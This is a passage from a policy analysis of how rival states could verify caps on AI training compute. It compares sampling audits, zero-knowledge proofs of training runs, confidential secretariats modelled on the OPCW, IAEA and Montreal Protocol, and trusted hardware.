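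If the rule limits single training runs, the share of chip-hours left unexplained has to be very small. The example country's chips supply about 205 million chip-hours a quarter. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, takes only 281,000 chip-hours at full speed, so the accounts would have to cover 99.86 per cent of the total. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Running 2,000 chips for two months would use ten times the chip-hours that run needs, and they warn that methods based on sampling may not distinguish smaller violations from statistical noise.

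Repeated operations are a further problem because a job's result is the same whether the chips computed it once or five times. Running the job again confirms the result, but it doesn't show how many hours the chips originally spent on it. Honest developers often repeat work, for example by recomputing intermediate values to save memory or restarting after a fault. A dishonest developer could claim that a job did everything twice and use half of the reported hours for something else. Baker and colleagues outline ways to account for duplicated operations.

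One safeguard is to estimate the fastest the declared job could have run. If a job ran at 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed and a well-written version would reach 45 per cent, a third of its hours could have gone to hidden work. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the open research problems. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a loose limit on hidden use.

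Someone also has to run the sampled jobs again without stealing them. Scher and Thiergart would use a data centre that both sides trust, which they say would be difficult. Cankaya thinks rival states will never trust the same complex chip. In his design, the country, the verifier and a third party each bring their own computers to an isolated room inside the country's data centre. All three run the same sampled job, and no result leaves the room unless they agree. Small devices on the cables compute hashes of the data that crossed the network, and the verifier otherwise receives only these hashes. Much of this exists in other industries, but he describes the design as a draft and asks readers to find its mistakes.

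Sampling works better for logs than for sites because logs contain so many entries. In a large log, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of false entries and n is the number of checks. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a log in which 1 per cent of entries are false. That number is about the same for a log of thirty thousand entries as for one of thirty million. As with sites, though, sampling can't detect work that was left out of the log.

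### Proofs about training runs

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the trusted room, since the country would prove that it ran a job as recorded without showing the job to anyone. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published a design for this, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They argue, against the common view, that such proofs need not be prohibitively expensive for large models. They quote an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself, but put the extra cost to the developer at 2 to 10 per cent.

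The difference comes mostly from sampling. Older systems prove every multiplication, after converting the chips' rounded arithmetic into exact whole-number arithmetic. In the new design, the developer commits to a record of the whole run and proves only a few randomly chosen parts of it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that fixes the training procedure, the data and the model's starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts).
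2. Training proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the weights a little. At every step, the developer hashes six tables of intermediate numbers for each layer of the model and links the hashes in a chain.
3. Devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines, which gives the auditor a record that the developer didn't write.
4. The auditor seals a random number before training starts and opens it only after the chain is complete. This number decides which steps, layers and table entries to check.
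5. The developer runs the chosen parts again and proves that the results match the hashes, including the chips' rounding. The auditor never sees the model or the data.

Opening 4,605 entries of a table in which 1 per cent are wrong would miss all the errors about once in 10^20 tries. The auditor checks the steps much less thoroughly. If the auditor checks 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run and 1 per cent of all steps are false, the chance of missing every false step is about 0.004 per cent, but a single false step would go undetected 99 times out of 100. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this and call their method "detection-grade, not universal". This weakness matters less for a limit on operations than for a ban on certain training data, because hiding a lot of compute takes many false steps, or very large ones.

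The design can enforce such a limit directly. The developer declares a maximum number of operations at the start, and each proof carries a running count that must stay below it. The developer could try to evade the limit by training on more data than it declared. If it used twice as much, half of the steps would contain data missing from the published hash, and seven random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding one. Extra steps would also be visible as extra network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only the compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a run with a budget of $100 million.

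### How solid is the 2 to 10 per cent?

Only part of the estimate rests on measurements. The largest item is the overhead of making chips repeat a calculation bit for bit. The team measured this at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, depending on text length, for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. They then apply it to Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters trained on about 16,000 chips. Hashing adds an estimated 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. Both figures assume one way of dividing the work among chips. Large runs usually add a second, and the available repeatable settings for it cut communication speed between chips in a machine by 64 to 89 per cent. The team proposes new software to avoid this loss, but nobody has written it.

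The proofs themselves are further from a working system. Proving one full training step of the 405-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips, according to a calculation that relies on an untested proving speed. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to change each weight, in the chips' own arithmetic for a model of even a million parameters. The paper lists this among thirteen open problems and says that failure would force a redesign of the protocol. It forecasts a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, if work on several of these problems goes well at the same time. That looks optimistic, since the riskiest part of the plan has not yet worked on a small model.

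The design so far covers only one kind of training. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use a different part of the model for each word, and the reinforcement learning that now follows initial training, although many leading models rely on both. It also leaves out training runs spread over several data centres and traffic between the chips inside one machine. A cap on all operations would also have to include running finished models for users.

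Earlier assessments were more pessimistic. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper on monitoring compute concluded that proofs could not efficiently handle long training runs on models with billions of parameters. Baker and colleagues worried about secrecy as well as cost, because existing systems reveal the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues agree with both judgements about the older systems, and their new design keeps the architecture inside the sealed procedure. Cankaya prefers the isolated room and treats zero-knowledge proofs as his "tentative plan B". He calls reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof an open and intricate problem, and the new design depends most on this step. But he thinks proofs become useful once a verifier can run hundreds or thousands of checks per audit period, which is much easier than proving a whole run.

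Chips also make silent errors, in which the hardware returns a wrong number without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 of them in a run of this size. A sampled error would look just like cheating, and a cheater could pass off a false step as an error. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system together before they rely on it, and to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

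Even a perfect proof of a training run would cover only that run. Kimpson and colleagues note that proof-of-training protocols depend on the operator's cooperation, and an operator with a second, undeclared cluster would offer no proof for it. Proofs can therefore confirm how much compute the declared jobs used, but to check a cap on total use, the verifier must also know how many chips exist and what the chips not used for those jobs were doing.

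A correct total also doesn't show what the compute was for. The same 95,000 H100-equivalents could serve a country's hospitals or train a model that the treaty's drafters would want to stop. Cankaya expects that checking aggregates, such as a model's total training operations or the split between training and use, will not be enough against covert development. He would instead record evidence of every job, which is far more intrusive than a sealed list of sites. Governments could do without those records if they mainly want to limit the size of each other's AI capacity, but not if they want to rule out particular models.

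## Would a confidential secretariat do the job better?

Governments were checking each other's secret figures long before zero-knowledge proofs existed. They usually give the figures to a confidential secretariat, an international body that reads them under secrecy rules and publishes only its conclusions. Under a compute cap, the example country would send its four site figures to a small office, whose staff would add them up, ask about anything unusual and announce whether the total was within the cap. Treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear material and ozone-depleting gases already use bodies of this kind.

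### Chemical weapons: who reads the declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets industry make and trade many chemicals that could be used to make them. Member states report their yearly national total for each listed chemical to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with imports and exports broken down by partner country. They also declare each large plant site separately, including its address, capacity and quantities.

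Under *15 C.F.R. Part 710*, US firms that only trade the listed chemicals report to the Commerce Department, which adds their figures to the national totals but doesn't send the individual reports abroad. A compute agreement could treat small chip owners the same way.

The OPCW shares much of what it receives with its members. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lists members' yearly declarations among the data that staff routinely give to the other members, so that each can be confident the rest comply. Any member can also request a list of the declared plant sites for chemicals in the second of the treaty's three schedules. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, this list gives each site's owner, address and chemicals, but not its capacity or current quantities. Rivals with a compute cap would need a stricter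 rule, because their sites and the owners' names are part of what they want to hide.

The OPCW has tight rules on sharing information outside member governments. The declaring state chooses one of three secrecy levels for its information, and under the confidentiality policy in OPCW (2017), outsiders can receive a state's confidential information only if that state consents or the members decide to release it. Employees sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, and a state gets 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to its confidential information. If an employee leaked a state's figures, the employee could be dismissed and perhaps prosecuted, but the state couldn't claim damages from the OPCW, which accepts no liability when its staff break these rules.

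### Figures that don't match

The OPCW calls it a transfer discrepancy when one member declares an export and its partner declares a very different import. OPCW (2025) counted 807 large transfers between members in the declarations for 2023, and 567 (70 per cent) showed discrepancies. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 out of 817 (71 per cent) for 2019, so four years of follow-up made little difference.

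Many transfer discrepancies have mundane causes. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists typing mistakes, kilograms entered as tonnes, and "1,500", which means fifteen hundred in some countries and one and a half in others. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears as an export in one year and an import in the next. Countries also apply different national rules, which OPCW (2017) found to be the most common cause in the 2015 data. According to the WTO, OPCW members adopted a definition of "import" for use in declarations only in 2008.

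OPCW staff write to both governments, which recheck their records and return a form. In one of the guidance's examples, an exporter declares 55 tonnes and the importer 20. The exporter then finds that 20 of those tonnes were a different chemical. The gap shrinks from 35 tonnes to 15, which is below the 30-tonne threshold, and the staff close the case.

Chip shipments would cause similar confusion. One customs office might count servers while another counts the eight chips inside each, or a chip might change hands in a free port that everyone had overlooked.

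Inspectors also find errors during site visits. In 2024, the OPCW's inspectors visited 200 of the 5,072 industrial sites they could have inspected. They recorded no uncertainties, but they recommended adding information to the declarations for 108 sites, and three sites were not inspectable because of mistakes in the declarations.

### Nuclear accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps more of its information confidential. States send it accounts of their nuclear material, listing what arrived, what left and what remains. The agency matches shipments between countries, and its inspectors measure some of the material. Its standard agreement forbids it to pass on what it learns, except that its staff and its 35-state Board of Governors may see specific information they need for their work.

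The public learns little more than which type of conclusion the agency reached for each group of states. For some states, the agency concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, and for others, only that the declared material did. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* puts 106 countries in the second group, of which 60 were still being evaluated and 46 had no Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. A finding based on sealed figures alone would likewise cover only the declared chips.

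In 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq discovered that the government had built a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one. As a result, states began adopting the Additional Protocol in 1997.

The US Department of Energy (2021) explains that if a state's answers don't satisfy the agency, staff can take the matter to the Board, which can report non-compliance. Member governments also receive a yearly implementation report with more detail than the public statement. The report for 2019 (IAEA, 2020) has sections on difficulties in obtaining information and access.

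### Weighted caps on ozone-depleting gases

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 uses the arithmetic closest to that of a compute cap. It weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys. The refrigerant CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and HCFC-22 a weight of 0.055, so 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 count as 55 tonnes of CFC-11. Countries report their production, imports and exports of each gas to the Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi, which applies the weights and compares the totals with each country's limits.

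The Secretariat publishes weighted totals for groups of gases, which hide the amount of any single gas. But if a country has only one producer, its national production figure is that company's figure. The members agreed in 1989 that the Secretariat would keep secret any data a government marked confidential, and combine them with other countries' data before publishing. Another government can still read them if it promises in writing to keep them secret. When a country exceeds a limit, a committee of ten member states asks for an explanation and usually agrees on a plan for returning to compliance.

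This system has no international inspectors, but atmospheric measurements provide a check on it. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had declared almost no production for years. Other researchers later traced around half or more of the rise to eastern China. Nobody could have found this from the declarations alone. Chips leave no trace in the air, and power use and satellite pictures are much rougher checks.

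### Leaks, break-ins and accusations

In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers outside the OPCW's headquarters. Their rented car, parked at the hotel next door, had equipment in the boot for breaking into wireless networks. The OPCW was then analysing the nerve agent used to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury. The Dutch expelled the men and, in October, published the details, but Russia called the trip routine.

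The OPCW has also had trouble with insiders. After its inspectors investigated an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, internal documents that questioned the official findings appeared online in 2019. An inquiry concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had deliberately breached confidentiality. They and their supporters regarded this as whistleblowing. For a compute regime, the motive would hardly matter, because a leak exposes a site's figure whether the leaker is a spy or a whistleblower.

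In 2012 hackers published experts' contact details taken from an old IAEA server. In June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which is marked for official use only, is on a public law blog, though someone entitled to release it may have done so.

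Inspected states have also made accusations. Iran's nuclear chief told the IAEA's general conference in September 2012 that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. Explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant a month earlier, and he said an inspector had asked for an unannounced visit soon afterwards. He offered no proof of a connection. Iraq's complaints about UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s were better founded. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without the UN body's knowledge.

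None of these cases is known to have exposed a full set of national declarations, which counts in the secretariats' favour. But attackers would put more effort into stealing a list of chip counts at US and Chinese data centres than a list of chemical plants.

### Reading the figures or sealing them

Both approaches need inspectors, agreed weights and some way to find undeclared sites. They differ mainly in what happens to the figures afterwards.

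| | A secretariat reads the figures | The figures stay sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to trust | Its staff, its computers and the host country | The proof system and each side's own programs |
| What one breach can expose | Every declarant's figures, past and present | One declarant's figures, or those that inspectors have opened |
| An odd figure | Staff notice it and ask | It goes unnoticed unless a range proof fails |
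| A late correction | Staff amend the record | The declarant seals a new figure and proves how it differs |
| A new type of chip | Staff can estimate a provisional weight | The parties need a rule for unlisted chips |
| Main cost besides inspections | Analysts and secure offices | Cryptographers and audits |
| Time to set up | Years, unless an existing body takes it on | Perhaps months for the programs, longer for the agreement |
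| Explaining the result | A written finding with reasons | A yes or no that experts have to vouch for |

Syria's case is the best argument for letting people read the figures. After Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, OPCW staff compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews. Their questions led Syria to amend it 20 times, adding a production plant, four research and development sites and six chemical agents. A sealed declaration with a valid zero-knowledge proof would have prompted none of those questions.

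Syria also shows that a secretariat cannot always get full answers by asking. After more than ten years, 19 of the 26 issues the staff had raised were still open, and in late 2024 the OPCW's head reported that Syria's declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete". After the government fell that December, the OPCW expected to finally learn the full extent of the programme. Treaty members can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any suspected site, but none had done so by the end of 2024.

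Ordinary discrepancies would be hard to resolve if the figures were sealed. Suppose the exporting and importing countries each seal the number of chips shipped in a cryptographic commitment. If the numbers agree, dividing one commitment by the other gives a commitment to zero, which the two governments can prove by revealing the difference between their blinding values. If chip shipments matched as poorly as chemical ones, this test would fail seven times in ten and would not show why. Someone would then have to open the entries and compare invoices, which is a secretariat's job. The Massachusetts team mentioned earlier could correct its workforce data only because it could read the forms.

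Range proofs can catch the largest errors. Outsiders could use the power supply of the example country's first site to estimate that it has between 38,000 and 67,000 H100-equivalents. The verifier can divide the site's commitment, 778, by 4^38 to get 1469, a commitment to the 2 units by which the figure exceeds the lower bound. The country proves that the committed number isn't negative, and does the same for the upper bound. If a clerk had typed 4 instead of 40, the proof would fail. The proofs confirm the outsiders' estimate, so a country might not want to provide them for every site.

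A country can also correct a site's figure without revealing it. The second site's commitment, 465, hides 25 with a blinding value of 5. If the country discovers that the true figure is 28, it publishes a new commitment, 857, with a blinding value of 12. Dividing 857 by 465 gives 1063, and the country shows that this equals 4^3 × 9^7 by revealing the 3 and the 7. The verifier learns that the site's figure has risen by 3 but not the figure itself. The country then gives a new proof for the total, which is now 98. The treaty should stop corrections once inspectors have announced which sites they will visit, because otherwise a country could correct only the false entries that inspectors were about to find.

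Deciding how to count new kinds of item is a political problem under either approach. Members of the chemical treaty first changed its lists in 2019, more than a year after the Salisbury poisoning. The 2024 *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority CWC counts 84 newly added chemicals on the strictest list. Chipmakers, by contrast, release new models every year or two. A secretariat could at least test a new chip in private and suggest a provisional weight for it. Governments that hold only each other's sealed figures would have to agree on the weight themselves.

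### Why a state might still prefer the seal

The OPCW can dismiss an employee who leaks a figure, or waive his immunity, but it can't make a rival forget where 42 per cent of a country's chips are. If the figures are sealed, someone who steals the verifier's whole archive gets only commitments that reveal nothing and the few figures that inspectors have seen, so a country doesn't need to judge whether the secretariat's newest analyst works for someone else.

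Politics can also stop a secretariat from working. In October 2017, a joint UN and OPCW team found that Syria had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team closed at the end of the year. Two governments that exchange proofs can check them without anyone's vote, and can check the same proofs again ten years later. Either can still refuse to send a proof, but the refusal would at least be obvious.

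These advantages apply more to honest mistakes and theft than to fraud. A flaw in the proof system could let a country forge its total undetected, as the Orchard case showed for a currency. An analyst working from a spreadsheet can be bribed but isn't vulnerable to this kind of flaw.

A confidential secretariat and a cryptographic system would differ little in cost. The OPCW spends roughly 80 million euros a year and has about 500 staff, but much of that money pays for inspections and other work that sealed figures would not replace. An office that only received and compared compute declarations from a few countries might need a few dozen people. Either approach would be cheap compared with a single large data centre, which costs billions.

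Setting up a new international body is slow. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. Experts had drafted its confidentiality policy by mid-1995, and the members adopted it two years later. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would grow out of existing national institutes, and expects that this may take years or decades. The Montreal Protocol took effect faster, 16 months after its signing, but it relied on national reports and had no inspectors to organise. Bulletproofs already exist, and two governments could write and check their own programs while diplomats were still negotiating the new body.

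Ministers are used to written findings from a named official, who can answer questions in person. With a proof, they would see a program print "valid" and would have to rely on their own cryptographers, much as they already rely on engineers for missile data. In court or before an arbitration panel, a proof may have the advantage. If an inspector counts 48,000 H100-equivalents at a site and the country's commitment opens to 40,000, a judge needs only to accept one calculation that any expert can repeat. A secretariat's conclusion could rest on interviews and judgement, and the accused state can attack the credibility of the people who reached it.

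### A secretariat that holds only sealed figures

The two approaches can be combined. A secretariat could receive commitments and proofs instead of figures, check them, draw the sites for inspection at random and keep the archive. Its inspectors would see the figures for the sites they visit. The office would hold much less for intruders like the Russian officers with the car to steal.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed something similar for nuclear disarmament. A state commits to a complete declaration of its sites and assets on the first day, so it can't later drop a site, but it reveals the sensitive parts one at a time as inspections and diplomacy advance. Their example is North Korea, which would be reluctant to hand over what amounts to a target list before receiving anything in return. The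 design doesn't concern totals, but if its sealed entries were Pedersen commitments, the verifier could also check a cap on the first day.

This secretariat would still struggle with odd figures. The treaty could let it demand an explanation when an entry fails a test, and let the declarant choose between opening the entry to two or three named analysts and accepting an inspection. Most mix-ups would then end as they do at the OPCW, with a letter correcting an error such as confusing tonnes with kilograms, and the analysts would see only the disputed entries.

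### One computing party among several

For a joint cap, the secretariat could serve as the neutral member of a group of computing parties, a role that suits it better than holding everyone's figures. Under the bloc rule described earlier, the states could accept the secretariat even if each suspected it of leaking to the other side, a prudent suspicion after the experience with inspectors in Iraq. The secretariat also has legal immunity in its host country, which a university or cloud company may lack, so a local court can't simply order it to copy its shares.

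The same secretariat would probably send inspectors to the sites, and their reports would contain real figures. If it kept those reports on the same network as its shares, a single intruder could get both. Using separate staff and machines for each would reduce the risk at little cost.

### A chip in place of a trusted body

Secure hardware could remove the people altogether. For a joint cap, a processor with a trusted execution environment, the sealed area mentioned earlier, would work like this:

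1. The declarants agree on a short program that adds their figures and compares the total with the cap.
2. The processor loads the program in its sealed area, computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each declarant checks the signature, which shows that the agreed program is running on a genuine chip, and sends its figure encrypted so that only the sealed area can read it.
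4. The program outputs "within the cap" or "over the cap", and nothing else.

Confidential computing does the same job as multiparty computation without the rounds of messages, and it is fast enough for much larger calculations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, finds hardware checks particularly attractive where the parties can't identify a third party they all trust. The board warns, however, that today's confidential computing is unlikely to keep data secret from every state.

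That warning looks justified. In October 2025 academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server chips, including keys used to sign the hash in step 2. With such a key, a cheat can run any program and present it as the agreed one. The manufacturers don't count attacks by someone with physical access among those these features protect against, but under a treaty the government hosting the machine would have that access.

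A declarant that trusts a chip's signature must also trust the manufacturer's key, and rivals have good reasons not to. For decades, more than a hundred governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In 2020 the press revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its products. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having built. The Chinese concern had some basis, since US lawmakers had proposed two months earlier that exported AI chips should report their location. The US has itself barred new telecoms equipment from Huawei on security grounds.

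The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that several countries audit the hardware and software for backdoors, and that the parties build and guard neutral data centres together. Expert estimates for verification hardware that would work between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Auditing a modern processor is extremely hard because it has billions of transistors and a malicious change could be tiny.

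An old, simple processor is enough to check a compute cap. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a device for comparing the radiation signatures of nuclear warheads around the 6502, the chip in the Apple II home computer. The chip dates from 1975, when nobody could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. It has only a few thousand transistors, so inspectors can compare a sample with the original layout under a microscope. Each side could buy old chips second-hand and let the other pick which ones to use. Such a machine could add up a few dozen site figures and light a green or red lamp to show whether the total is within the cap. It could also hash each figure together with a long random number and compare the result with a hash the declarant had already published, which would take a few seconds per site. The two governments would still have to guard the room,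 and wipe or destroy the machine afterwards.
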